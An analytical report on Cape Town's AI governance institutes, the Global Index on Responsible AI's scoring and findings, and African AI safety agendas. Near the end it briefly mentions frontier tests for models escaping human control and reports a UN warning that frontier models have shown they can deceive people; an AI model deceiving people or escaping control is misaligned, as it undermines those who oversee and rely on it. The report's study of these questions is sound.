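# Cape Town and the Western Cape as a centre of AI governance research in Africa

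## How did AI governance research take hold in Cape Town, and what do its researchers argue?

Cape Town, the capital of South Africa's Western Cape province, is home to two of Africa's best-known AI policy institutes. Research ICT Africa (ICT stands for information and communication technology) has worked on telecoms, data and digital policy for more than two decades. The Global Center on AI Governance (the Center), a think tank founded in early 2024, produces the Global Index on Responsible AI, which ranks countries by how they govern AI. The region also has research groups at the University of Cape Town and Stellenbosch University, the mathematics institute AIMS South Africa, the data-science company Zindi and several AI start-ups. The province and the city each run their own digital programmes.

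AI governance means the laws, policies, institutions and practices that direct and limit how societies make and use AI, including data protection statutes and city rules for buying software. Cape Town researchers often use two related terms. The index defines responsible AI as AI designed, used and governed to respect human rights, prevent harm and serve the public good. AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, which for the Cape Town groups includes social harms such as disinformation and disrupted labour markets as well as technical failure.

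### From telecoms regulation to AI

Alison Gillwald, the founding director of Research ICT Africa, was previously a regulator. According to the University of Cape Town's profile *Prof Alison Gillwald*, she set up the policy department of the Independent Broadcasting Authority, joined the founding council of South Africa's telecoms regulator in 1997, and in 1999 started a centre at the University of the Witwatersrand to train people across southern Africa for such work. At Research ICT Africa she combined advice to governments with field research on who is and isn't online. She led the team that gave the African Union technical help with its Data Policy Framework, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Alison Gillwald*. Inequality was the constant theme of this work. In its submission to the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement on digital technology, Research ICT Africa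 asked what a just compact for Africa would look like, and it later asked much the same question about AI.

Funding for AI work came through Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D), whose African programme began in 2020. According to Research ICT Africa's *2026 Just AI Conference*, AI4D's backers are Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) and the Swedish aid agency Sida. The index began at Research ICT Africa, where Rachel Adams, a scholar of human rights law and philosophy, worked at the time. A companion project, the African Observatory on Responsible AI, has gathered research and trained policymakers since 2021.

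In early 2024 Adams and Fola Adeleke, a specialist in investment law and human rights, founded the Global Center on AI Governance. The Center announced in its launch statement that it would house both the Observatory and the index, and the index's first edition followed in June. The Center therefore began with about three years of existing work and a network of more than 160 researchers and partners.

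Governments and international bodies soon called on its staff. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists Adams as co-lead drafter of the African Union's Continental AI Strategy and Adeleke as a member of the committee that wrote Nigeria's national strategy. Both also joined the working group on South Africa's strategy. UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency, chose the Observatory's team to assess how ready nine southern and eastern African countries were for ethical AI. This is a strong record for a first year, though some of the evidence for the Center's influence is circular. The annual report counts citations of the index in nine UNESCO readiness reports, but the Center's own people led the assessments in those nine countries.

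Both institutes have since had changes in leadership. Pria Chetty became executive director of Research ICT Africa on 1 July 2025, after a six-month handover that the board described in the institute's *Pria Chetty assumes role of Executive Director from 1 July* (2025). Gillwald is now Emeritus Distinguished Fellow there, according to Tech Policy Press' *Alison Gillwald*, and runs a doctoral programme in digital and data governance at the University of Cape Town. At the Center, Adams remains chief executive and Adeleke executive director, but both have also taken posts abroad. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026), Adams has also been executive director of Cambridge University's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence since January 2026, and Adeleke became an assistant professor at Saint Mary's University in Canada in August 2025. The Center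 describes its staff of 13 as a "globally distributed team", so they may not all work in Cape Town.

### What a justice test adds to an ethics test

Research ICT Africa's main theoretical contribution, *RIA Just AI Framework of Inquiry*, appeared in October 2025. In it, Chetty and the institute's deputy director, Araba Sey, set out nine connected lines of questioning for people who make or regulate AI. They range from structural inequality and data justice to democratic governance and environmental sustainability.

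A case raised at the institute's 2026 conference shows how this approach differs from an ordinary ethics checklist. A lender trains a credit-scoring model on past loans. Rural women had little access to formal loans for decades, so the data contain little in their favour. The model may well pass an auditor's fairness check by treating similar applicants similarly, yet still carry the old exclusion forward. Research ICT Africa's *What does Just AI look like in practice?* (2026) adds that the algorithm makes this exclusion harder to scrutinise and gives it new authority.

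Research ICT Africa's *Beyond fairness* (2026) lists the questions that a justice approach raises instead: who builds a system, who owns the computers and networks behind it, who holds the data, where the gains go and who is shut out. An earlier question is whether anyone should have designed the system in its present form at all. A checklist rarely covers this question, because auditors usually apply it once a system exists.

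In the fullest application from the conference, Melissa Omino, Leonida Mutuku, Mark Irura and Loise Mboo examined a proposed framework for a Kenya Language Corpus, a large store of text and speech on which developers could train models in Kenyan languages. They argued that speakers now often supply such data through online piecework platforms, for very little pay, to train models that they will never own and may never use. The proposal covers property and money, in addition to the questions of consent, privacy and perhaps dialect balance that an ethics review would raise. Language communities would hold rights in the data, the state would fund the store, and users would share benefits with contributors on a tiered scale. Research ICT Africa's *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI* (2026) takes the same position and calls for an end to "openwashing", its term for large firms using open-source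 licences to obtain unpaid local labour.

Such an arrangement is hard to sustain. The four researchers wanted a repository that would last for decades, safe from changes of government and from private capture, and they presented this as a problem still to solve. Charging for the data is also difficult, because any fee falls on a Nairobi start-up as well as on a multinational. Tiered fees could spare the start-up, but then somebody must be able to enforce the top tier against a company with no office in Kenya.

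Four fellows of the Just AI project have tried to turn the framework into advice for governments. In *The foundations of justice-centred AI governance*, which addresses southern African states, Achancho, Brown and colleagues argued that rules about ethics, fairness or transparency alone often fail to address who holds power and who is accountable for failures. Their most concrete demand, reported in Research ICT Africa's *Governance beyond ethics* (2026), is for laws requiring AI systems to be traceable, so that an injured person can find out what caused the harm and who is liable for it. One of the fellows, Simbarashe Knox Kaneunyenye, also called for binding instruments. At the conference, Jonas Kgomo proposed a redress clause for harms that surface late, such as a misdiagnosis that nobody notices for twenty years.

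It is still unclear how much the framework changes in practice. Research ICT Africa's *New conference proceedings* volume contains eighteen papers that apply it to subjects from biometrics to policing, which shows that researchers find it usable. However, all eighteen came from a conference held by the institute that wrote the framework, and a ministry cannot use a set of questions to decide what to do when two good answers conflict. The institute insists that Just AI "cannot be a checklist", which is a fair philosophical position but makes the framework awkward to use for an official who has to draft a clause. Besides injustice, there are more ordinary obstacles such as funding. In the view of Sally Ncube, the keynote respondent at the conference, hopeful strategy documents get stuck at the phrase "subject to availability of funding".

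The framework also starts from contestable premises. Research ICT Africa's *Africa Just AI Lab*, which has been refining it with governments and companies since October 2025, takes as established that AI systems extract value from Africans without reciprocal benefit or control. Readers who doubt this will find the nine inquiries less compelling. Adams's book is the most ambitious defence of a similar premise from Cape Town.

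### What South Africans know about AI

Both institutes want the people whom AI affects to have a say in governing it. A survey by the Center suggests how far South Africa is from that. With support from IDRC and FCDO, the Center designed a set of questions on AI for the 2024/25 round of the South African Social Attitudes Survey, which the Human Sciences Research Council has run every year since 2003 (Junck, Maliti and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond the hype*). Fieldworkers interviewed a nationally representative sample of 3,095 people aged 16 and over, in towns and rural areas across all nine provinces, in whichever official language each person preferred.

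*One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (2025), an article in The Conversation by two of the survey's authors, reports that 37% of those interviewed had never heard of AI and another 36% had heard of it but knew very little. Most of what people knew came from social media. Only 4% had learned about AI through formal education and 2% through work or professional training. Nearly 47% thought its effect on society was largely positive, while 40% leaned neither way. Respondents trusted the government most to use AI in health and education, but these were also the areas where they wanted limits, especially on care without human supervision.

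The opinion figures warrant more caution than the awareness figures because, if the interviewers asked everyone about social effects, many of the answers were first reactions to an unfamiliar word.

iAfrica reported a very different result from a survey by Google and the polling company Ipsos, in which 70% of South African adults had used an AI chatbot, 25 percentage points more than in 2023. The difference most likely comes from who was surveyed. Creamer Media's *South African online population expresses optimism about AI* described an earlier round of the Google survey as one of people online, whereas the Center's sample included people with no internet connection. Wording may also matter, since people can use a chatbot without associating it with the term "AI". The Center's figure is more useful to a government planning public consultation, because a law on AI will also apply to people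 who are offline.

### The argument of The New Empire of AI

Adams (2024) argues in *The New Empire of AI* that growing inequality is the greatest single threat to what AI could achieve. This is the broadest claim to have come out of the Cape Town institutes. In her view, AI rests on an already unequal global system of power, and as wealthy nations compete to lead in the technology, it is likely to widen the gap between those who gain from it and those it subjugates.

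"Empire" here means a relation in which some countries supply the materials and the work while others own the product and decide what it is for. It has little to do with annexed territory. Other scholars have used similar language about South Africa. In an article on digital colonialism, summarised by the London School of Economics (LSE), Michael Kwet argues that American power lies in the control of software, hardware and networks. Adams's concept of empire is broader and includes whose knowledge and values count.

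Her argument begins with AI's physical basis. The University of Cape Town's *The Global Empire of AI* (2025), written after the book's launch there, describes the minerals, the undersea cables, and the data centres that use energy and water. The term "the cloud" obscures all this, because it is hard to imagine anyone owning a cloud or answering for it. Once people see that AI has a location, they can ask who bears its burdens and who takes its profits.

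The same question applies to labour, data and computing power. Research ICT Africa's work on labour includes the piecework behind language models. On data, the institute argues that AI-generated crop advice in Cameroon draws on knowledge that local farmers built up over generations, almost certainly without crediting or paying them. On computing power, Loise Ochanda told the 2026 conference that Kenya's draft AI bill treats AI as a route to development, although the country has limited capacity for the data centres this would take.

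A United Nations advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, many of them African, had no part in the major international initiatives on AI governance. Countries that are left out tend to receive standards that others wrote for different conditions. Participants at the book launch added that AI is a political project that reduces a good life to productivity and efficiency.

These links vary in strength. The exclusion from rule-making and the dependence of many African states on imported technology are both documented. The claim that AI will widen the gap between countries is a forecast, which assumes that those who own the models and computers will reinvest their gains and pull ahead faster than everybody else can catch up. That is plausible, but examples of unfair exchange do not establish it.

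Adams wants to halt AI's present course, change the incentives, and decentralise both the production and use of AI away from wealthy nations. If this happens, she believes AI could still deliver on its promise of a better world for all.

An economist might object that countries can gain from a technology without owning it. If 70% of adults in one of the world's most unequal countries have used a chatbot, people are benefiting from technology they don't own, even allowing for a sample that leans towards people online. The Center has gathered evidence of this kind. It led a network of experts who supported 50 projects that tried generative AI on social and economic problems in low- and middle-income countries. The Gates Foundation gave the projects more than $7.5 million. An article by almost 70 authors in *Nature Computational Science* drew on such projects and described both AI's potential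 to advance development goals and serious barriers to building systems that fit local conditions.

Adams could best reply that using a model is different from controlling it. A clinic that relies on a foreign model benefits from it but has no say over its price, which languages it handles well or what happens to patients' data. This is a good reply, but it narrows the claim to say that poorer countries may gain in absolute terms while falling further behind in relative terms. "Empire" suggests something worse, and the two readings call for different policies. If the absolute gains are large, poor people would also lose something if the present course were halted.

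Her remedy is also hard to reconcile with her evidence. If data centres are a burden because of the power and water they use, building more of them in Africa would extend that burden to the continent. One way to avoid this is to decentralise ownership and purpose first, through computing facilities shared by several countries and smaller models for local languages.

Research ICT Africa's own fellows point to fragmented bureaucracies, uneven regulators and weak enforcement in sub-Saharan Africa. Colonial history only partly explains these problems, and they are the ones African governments can most readily change by themselves.

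### Who pays

IDRC and FCDO fund both institutes through AI4D. Their money supports Research ICT Africa's Just AI project, as well as the Center's index, its Observatory and a newer joint venture on AI safety with the University of Cape Town. In 2025/26 the Center also listed the Gates Foundation, the philanthropy Luminate, the German development agency GIZ and South Africa's science department among its funders. Research on freeing Africa from the decisions of wealthy countries depends heavily on the aid budgets of Canada and Britain. The researchers know this, and speakers at the 2026 conference warned against donor dependency.

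Such funding can also disappear. The Center's launch statement listed the American aid agency USAID as a backer, but the first annual report did not list it among the funders, and the agency has since closed.

Funding from technology companies raises a different problem. Meta was among the Center's funders in 2024/25, when it commissioned a study of AI in Africa. The project also produced policy briefs on open-source AI, which Meta had a commercial reason to promote because it publishes openly available models. The following year, Meta commissioned a report on aligning AI rules across Africa, the Middle East and Turkey. Google commissioned model frameworks for regulatory test schemes and for cross-border cooperation on data protection, as well as training materials for data protection authorities. The Center piloted the training playbook with South Africa's Information Regulator, whose remit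 includes companies like Google. The Center's reports now list both companies as partners.

None of this proves that a sponsor has distorted a finding, and Adams published her book in a year when Meta was listed as a funder. But the safeguards look weak. Two of the three directors on the Center's board are its own chief executive and executive director, and its international advisory board includes Meta's director of privacy and data policy for the region. Readers have reason to treat the commissioned reports with more caution than the survey or the index, especially where a recommendation suits the client. The Center has also been helping the South African government with its national AI strategy, and in its 2025/26 report it announced a series of events with Google on the priorities that should shape the country's AI policy.

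## How does the Global Index on Responsible AI score countries, and what has it found?

The index scores each country from 0 to 100. The Center released the second edition, which covers 135 countries and jurisdictions, in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*.

### From documents to a score

A network of more than 160 researchers, reviewers and coordinators gathered the evidence for the 2026 edition. Governments had no say in whether their country took part. In each country, a researcher searched for laws, strategies, official reports, consultation records and other public documents in the national languages, and answered standard questionnaires about them. A coordinator, a separate reviewer and a central data team then checked the answers.

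The questionnaires supply 23 of the 38 indicators, according to *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026). The other 15 come from existing international datasets on topics such as the rule of law, cybersecurity and the affordability of phones.

Seventeen of the questionnaire indicators concern government policy, on topics from children's rights to public procurement. A country can earn up to 22 points on each topic. Up to 16 are for frameworks, meaning laws, policies, strategies or guidelines on AI that a government has issued. Up to 12 of these depend on the type of document, with a guideline earning 7 and a draft earning 1. The other 4 are for a framework that applies across sectors, followed a consultation, provides for its own implementation and covers the topic fully. The remaining 6 points are for government initiatives,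 which range from training courses to oversight bodies. Each initiative earns 2 points, and at most three count.

The Center converts every indicator to a scale of 0 to 100 and sorts the indicators into three pillars. AI policy carries 60% of the weight, civil society engagement 10%, and "enabling conditions", which uses the 15 outside datasets, 30%.

Take an invented country that scores 30 for AI policy, 40 for civil society and 50 for enabling conditions. Its total is 0.6 × 30 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.3 × 50, or 37. (The Center does this sum separately for five subject areas, or dimensions: inclusion, ethics and the environment, work and skills, safety, and the government's own use of AI. It then averages the five results, which comes to the same thing.)

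A separate indicator lowers this total if researchers find that the government has used AI in ways that the index classes as an unacceptable risk, such as mass facial recognition in public spaces or social scoring. One documented category of misuse cuts the total by 4%, two by 7%, three by 9% and four or more by 10%. A single category would lower the invented country's score from 37 to 35.5.

### What the points reward

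In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, the report on the second edition, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) argue that voluntary commitments cannot give people rights and that governments need enforceable rules. But the index's scoring table gives enforceability little weight. Out of the 22 points available on a topic, a binding policy earns one more than a non-binding policy, which is less than a government can gain by running one training course. If a country had non-binding frameworks on all 17 topics and made every one enforceable, its total score would rise by at most 2.7 points out of 100.

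Another rule can lower a country's score for having a second framework on the same topic. When a researcher records two frameworks, the country receives the average of their scores, so a law worth 15 points and a guideline worth 9 yield 12, which is less than the law would have earned alone. Adeleke and colleagues give the two documents equal weight because they assume the documents complement each other, but that would be a better reason to add the scores than to average them.

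These problems affect the ranking more than they affect the report's main findings. Adams and colleagues relied mostly on simple counts, such as the number of countries with a binding framework on a topic, because they thought readers would find them clearer than scores.

### The first edition

The 2024 edition covered 138 countries and 19 themes. About 15 organisations took part, according to IDRC's *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections*. The Netherlands came first, followed by Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Global Center on AI Governance's *AI Governance Fails to Deliver* (2024) reported that 39% of the countries had a national AI strategy, but that most of these strategies were not enforceable.

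The Netherlands is fifth in the 2026 edition, but this does not mean that its governance got worse, because the Center changed its method too much for scores to be compared between editions. The 2026 edition gives credit only to civil society, where the 2024 edition also credited universities and companies. It also counts up to three initiatives per theme instead of one government action, and scores background conditions as a pillar instead of using them to adjust the other scores. Adeleke and colleagues advise readers to compare only the underlying evidence, such as whether a framework exists and whether it is binding, on 14 indicators that they matched across the editions.

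### What the 2026 edition found

Norway came first with 75.3 and South Sudan last with 4.0. The average was roughly 35. Countries in the Global North averaged 55 and those in the Global South 27, based on a United Nations classification of developed and developing economies. Africa's average of 21.8 was the lowest of any region, though its 39 countries varied widely. Nigeria scored highest among them with 45.9, which placed it 38th overall.

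Researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a country had an active framework on one of the topics. The figure was 66% in the Global North and 45% in the Global South. This measure is generous, because a single activity counts as implementation. Seventy countries had run training courses or workshops to implement a framework, but only 28 had set up an independent oversight body and 22 a system for monitoring and evaluation.

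Governments also expect less transparency from themselves than from others. In 58% of countries a framework deals with the transparency of AI systems, but only 18% of countries, none of them among the 39 in Africa, require the government to disclose the algorithms it uses. A middle-income country can require this, as Colombia did in a binding 2025 directive that obliges state bodies to publish each system's purpose, developer and data.

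The index found a similar imbalance in policies on work. Frameworks on retraining exist in 72 countries, but frameworks protecting workers from AI-related harm exist in 39, and only two of those are in Africa. This gap is serious because people in Africa label data and moderate content for foreign AI companies.

The Global South has been catching up in the number of topics its frameworks cover. The average country there covered 4.7 topics in 2026, against 2.5 in 2024, which is an increase of 83% before rounding. The Global North rose by 35%, from 8.2 to 11.1. But 78% of the cases in the Global South rest on non-binding documents, compared with 42% in the Global North. (The counts of recent frameworks are not quite consistent. The report's summary has 164 non-binding frameworks out of 215, and its main text 150 out of 197. Both come to 76%.)

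The European Union's AI Act accounts for most of the growth in binding rules, with 51 of the 76 cases in which a country gained enforceable coverage of a topic between the editions. The number is this high because the index credits the Act to each of the 21 member states assessed, which is reasonable since it binds them all. African Union members get no credit for the Continental AI Strategy alone, which Adams helped to draft, because the index accepts international frameworks only where they bind at national level.

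Two forewords to the report offer explanations for the low scores in poorer countries. Robert Opp, chief digital officer of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), points to shortages of money, infrastructure and technical staff, as well as weak bargaining power. Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, focuses almost entirely on bargaining power, arguing that these countries must regulate technologies that they depend on and cannot yet replace. He cites Peru's binding AI rules and Uruguay's law on platform workers as proof that the countries do not lack legal skill. These examples also weaken his explanation somewhat, because Peru and Uruguay passed these laws despite depending on foreign technology.

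### The penalty for misuse

Researchers found credible evidence of unacceptable-risk uses by governments in 35 countries. More than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance.

Norway, which had no deduction, ranked first only because of the penalty. The Netherlands' pillar scores total 77.2, the highest of any country, but the full 10% deduction lowers this to 69.5. The Netherlands received that deduction even though it is one of the few countries with a public register of government algorithms, while Turkmenistan, one of the world's most closed states, lost nothing. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that open countries may suffer from "detection bias", because misuse is easier to document where information is available and civil society is strong.

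They also concede that a government responsible for serious violations can still score relatively well. China received the maximum deduction and still came 42nd, well above the world average. They argue that researchers found cases in a wide range of countries, which shows that the evidence can be collected, and that publishing it may encourage others to investigate. These are good reasons to collect the data, but less convincing reasons to include them in the score. The penalty is too small to distinguish grave abusers but large enough to change the order of the leading countries, partly according to how open they are.

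### South Africa as a test case

South Africa scored 29.7 and came 77th, behind ten other African countries. Comparing it with Nigeria and with Libya, which ranked one place lower, shows that its result depends heavily on how the Center weights the pillars. The last column shows each total recalculated with equal weights.

| | AI policy | Civil society | Enabling conditions | Published score | Score with equal weights |
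|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 51.2 | 26.9 | 41.8 | 45.9 | 40.0 |
| South Africa | 10.8 | 43.7 | 62.7 | 29.7 | 39.1 |
| Libya | 32.0 | 2.9 | 32.5 | 29.2 | 22.5 |

South Africa has the highest civil society score in Africa and the second-highest score for enabling conditions, after Mauritius. But it scores below the African average of about 14 on AI policy, the pillar that counts most towards the total, because its national AI policy was still unfinished when the evidence period closed. Nearly two thirds of its total score comes from general conditions such as courts, data protection and public services, which measure little of what the government has done on AI.

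The Center commissioned a statistical audit to test how much such choices affect the ranking. The audit recalculated the ranking under 47 sets of assumptions, with different weights, scales and ways of averaging. Adeleke and colleagues publish a range of ranks for each country, based on the more conventional sets and leaving out the country's highest and lowest rank. South Africa's published rank of 77th is near the bottom of its range, which runs from 48th to 79th and is one of the widest of any country. Equal weights alone would lift it to about 49th in the world and third in Africa, almost level with Nigeria.

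Equal weights would be an odd way to measure AI governance, because everything a government does specifically about AI would count for only a third of the total. Adeleke and colleagues defend the present weights by arguing that government action is the main driver of responsible AI and that data on civil society are less reliable. They hope to give civil society more weight as the data improve. The weights originated in an exercise for the first edition, in which members of the Center's team divided 100 points among the pillars, so they reflect the judgement of a small group.

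South Africa's government appears to have done little on AI by African standards, but the country's institutions and civil society seem unusually well placed to hold it to account for a future policy. A single rank cannot show both. The wide range also means that a rise or fall of ten places in the middle of the table may mean very little.

Adeleke and colleagues call the audit independent, but this claim is weakly supported. They don't name the auditor, and Daniela Benavente, whom the main report thanks for its statistical review, is a co-author of the methodology. However, the Center has published its data and scoring script, so anyone who doubts the results can rerun the scoring.

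### Who uses the index, and what critics say

More than 30 publications from over 20 countries cited the index in 2025/26, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). They include work by the OECD, UNDP, UNICEF's research office, the Brookings Institution, and the governments of New Zealand and Australia. This is a respectable reach for an index with only one edition at the time. The citations show that researchers and officials find the data useful, but not that any government has changed a rule because of its score.

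Advocacy groups can use the results more directly. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* (2026) reported Nigeria's first place in Africa and called for a stronger framework. Nigeria's rank raises a question about the Center's double role, since Adeleke sat on the committee that wrote the national strategy, which now counts towards Nigeria's score. Nothing suggests that this influenced the score, and the Center's staff also advised South Africa, which came 77th. Still, the Center should preferably declare such ties next to the relevant scores.

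Puerta Pereira (2025) assessed the first edition in *The State of the Art of Existing AI Indexes*, an outside review of nine indexes. He credits the index with drawing on a large global research network. He mainly criticises it for measuring stated commitments and policies instead of how governments and companies actually deploy AI, and for basing scores on whatever self-reported data are available.

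The second edition partly addresses this by recording more initiatives per topic and checking whether a framework names a body to implement it, includes a budget and provides for monitoring. The people who code the evidence do not work on behalf of the governments, but much of that evidence is what governments publish about themselves. Adeleke and colleagues accept that differences in publication habits may affect the results. The index also does not assess whether a measure works or how AI systems affect people's rights, as they state, so a law that nobody obeys can score as well as an effective one.

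Puerta Pereira faults the rival readiness rankings by the consultancy Oxford Insights and the International Monetary Fund for using broad indicators that have little specifically to do with AI. His criticism now applies to this index too, because the Center has made background conditions a pillar. A country's share of low-carbon electricity makes up 3% of its total, as much as all its policies and initiatives on the environmental impact of AI. The audit found that leaving out the electricity figure would change the ranking more than leaving out any other indicator. Adeleke and colleagues reply that such conditions determine whether good AI governance is feasible, and that a separate pillar is easier to interpret than the hidden adjustment they used before. They are right on the second point, since the South African case shows that readers can at least see where the points came from.

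The index also leaves out the conduct of AI companies. Focusing on governments keeps the task manageable, but it neglects the questions about ownership and profit that Cape Town's researchers ask elsewhere. A country could rank well while its schools and hospitals ran on foreign systems whose makers the index does not assess.

The current edition counts evidence only up to 30 September 2025, nine months before publication. It therefore gives no points for laws passed in 2026 or for the Gambia's national centre for countering disinformation, which opened that year. The third edition will cover developments up to September 2027.

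## What do the universities and training institutes add?

The index records what governments have put in writing about AI. Testing how an AI system behaves in isiXhosa, or in a clinic with a poor connection, takes programmers, students and computers. A policy institute with a staff of 13 has few of these. The universities around Cape Town have more, and since 2025 the University of Cape Town (UCT) has directed some of its own towards AI safety.

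### The University of Cape Town

UCT coordinates its AI research through an AI Initiative, whose interim director is the applied mathematician Jonathan Shock. The UCT AI Initiative's *About us* lists a leadership group with members from philosophy, public law, statistics and neuroscience as well as computer science. Shock's group, Shocklab, works mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and on what happens when several such systems learn side by side. Tommie Meyer represents a separate AI Research Unit in the School of IT. Deshen Moodley holds a national research chair in AI systems that work alongside people instead of replacing them, according to the University of Cape Town's *UCT academic appointed SARChI Chair in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023).

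The university's Ethics Lab approaches AI from a medical perspective. Wellcome, a British health charity, funds its programme of residencies, webinars and small grants on the ethics of new health technologies, allAfrica reported. The lab and the Global Center on AI Governance also teach a short course on AI, ethics and policy in Africa, which the University of Cape Town advertised in 2025 as five weeks of online evening classes for R5,000. Both of that year's courses had more applicants than places, according to the Center, which paid for five African women to attend. The Center runs similar courses with universities in Pretoria and Johannesburg. More than 1,000 people registered for its free online introduction to responsible AI, which it had planned for 200.

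Computing power is a harder shortage to fix. African researchers often can't simply rent it from a cloud company because of incompatible payment systems, volatile exchange rates and data laws that hinder sharing across borders (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2026). UCT is planning the African Compute Initiative, a cluster of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. According to the UCT AI Initiative's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026), it will be the largest cluster for AI research at any African university. The money comes through AI4D, which also funds the region's two policy institutes. UCT aims to have the cluster running by about March 2027, with around 100 active users in the first year and 300, from at least five institutions, by the end of the third.

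Those targets look realistic, because UCT already runs a research cloud for astronomy and bioinformatics with more than 600 active users. But the project was still at the design stage when its partners first met in May 2026. Rob Simmonds, one of the cloud's administrators, warned them that a cluster loses value fastest in its first 18 months, so reliability from the start matters more than top speed.

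The partners also have to decide who gets to use the infrastructure. *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure* (Thwani, 2026) reports that the statistician Georgina Rakotonirainy listed several ideas of fairness, including equal shares, equal waiting times and equal access for each institution. These can conflict, because equal shares for every researcher would favour a large university such as UCT, while equal shares for every university would favour small ones.

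The cluster will also bring some of AI's electricity demand to Cape Town. UCT plans solar panels that should generate 220 to 240 megawatt-hours a year, an average of about 26 kilowatts. Two or three large GPU servers draw roughly that much when fully loaded, so the panels may cover only a small part of the cluster's demand.

### The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security

UCT and the Center launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security on 28 September 2025, according to Julius's *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (2025). Shock and Adams co-lead the hub, and AI4D funds it. The hub is AI4D's twelfth AI lab in sub-Saharan Africa and the first to specialise in policy and governance, according to IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*.

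The Hub has three years to produce research, train people and influence policy. Its training plans are the most specific. The UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists two honours courses (honours is the fourth year of a South African degree), a curriculum for policymakers, quarterly hackathons and workshops on red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave to find its faults. It also lists research places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. One doctoral place is not much for a body that wants to build African leadership in a research field, though some of the honours and master's students may continue.

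The main research project so far concerns harms to women and girls, such as fake intimate images. Researchers meet community organisations in what the Center calls learning circles, and use the discussions to draw up categories and registers of harm. By August 2026 the UCT AI Initiative had also taken applications for a master's fellowship in AI governance and harm mapping.

This groundwork is useful because regulators have little African evidence to go on. At a roundtable in February 2026, Chinasa Okolo, an AI policy specialist at the United Nations, said that searching existing AI incident databases for "Africa" brings up entries on African Americans. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), she also described automated grading systems that had disadvantaged students at African universities. A register that relied on court cases and news reports would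 probably miss many such harms.

The Hub's definitions don't fit this work very well. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) defines AI safety as technical solutions that keep systems reliable, and AI security as defending systems against malicious attack. Neither covers a man using an image generator to humiliate a colleague, because the system has not failed and nobody has attacked it. A broader definition, which the Hub's leaders helped write a month before the launch, does cover this case.

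### An African agenda for AI safety

That definition comes from Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. They treat AI safety as a field concerned with significant threats from AI to the security of people and the environment. They group the harms under the headings used in the International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned scientific review.

Malicious use includes police facial recognition, election deepfakes, voice-cloning fraud against mobile-money users, and propaganda by armed groups. Malfunction covers models that make mistakes because they learned mostly from American and European data, and diagnostic tools that stop working when the power fails. Systemic risks are the side effects of AI's spread. For example, call-centre and other outsourced office work brings Ghana about $200 million a year, and chatbots can now do part of it. Discarded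 hardware is another risk, since much of the world's electronic waste reaches informal recyclers and only 11 African countries have rules on it.

These harms occur outside Africa too, but Segun and colleagues argue that African conditions make them worse because the safeguards that limit the damage elsewhere are often weak or missing. Thirty-six of the continent's 54 countries have data protection laws, but enforcement is poor. A false rumour in Oromo or Kiswahili can spread further because platforms monitor those languages less closely. Where the state has little presence, there may be nobody to correct the rumour. Dependence on foreign suppliers leaves governments with little say over how a system works, and a lack of computing power makes it hard for African researchers to run their own large-scale tests of advanced models.

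The argument is convincing for language and enforcement, where the mechanism is clear, but some of the other evidence is weaker. The rumours that led people to attack health workers during the 2018 to 2020 Ebola outbreak show how dangerous disinformation can be, but they spread without generative AI. The headline finding, that only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on AI safety, comes from the first edition of the Center's own index, which used evidence only up to November 2023.

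Their plan has five parts:

- AI policy based on human rights, with priority for the people most exposed to harm
- an African AI Safety Institute to test models and study risks
- public education about AI, from schools to ministries
- an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages
- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety, with an initial mandate of ten years

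The plan has no budget and does not rank the harms. The early-warning system, which can flag "incendiary" messages across a country's social media, could help peacebuilders, but it could equally help the governments that Segun and colleagues describe as intolerant of opposition. Segun and colleagues would give journalists, community groups and the authorities access to the system, but they do not say who decides what it flags.

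### Broad and narrow ideas of safety

Most of the world's AI safety institutes have a narrower focus, testing the most advanced ("frontier") models for abilities that could lead to catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems or escaping human control.

In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa separates the risks of a model's abilities from the risks of its deployment. A model can pass every frontier test and still do harm in a welfare office that allows no appeal, or in a language nobody tested. She cites a finding by the UN's scientific panel on AI that machine translation had rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Many safety rules also depend on working courts, regulators and newspapers, since a company's transparency report achieves little if nobody has the power to act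 on it.

There are good reasons for the narrower focus too, and Orembo accepts that the concerns behind it are legitimate. Nobody can recall an engineered virus the way a lender can withdraw a biased credit model and compensate its victims. Africans would suffer wherever the outbreak began, often with fewer hospital beds than people elsewhere. Discrimination, labour rights and electronic waste already have regulators, however weak, while few people anywhere can test a model for dangerous abilities. If "AI safety" covers everything from e-waste to rogue systems, the term gives a small new institute no guide to what it should do first.

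At the February roundtable, Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, agreed that some scientists should study rogue AI, but said the real existential threats to Africa were the immediate ones to democracy, social harmony and human agency. Present and future harms are less distinct than this suggests. Orembo reports that scientists at a UN meeting in July 2026 warned that frontier models had already shown they could deceive people.

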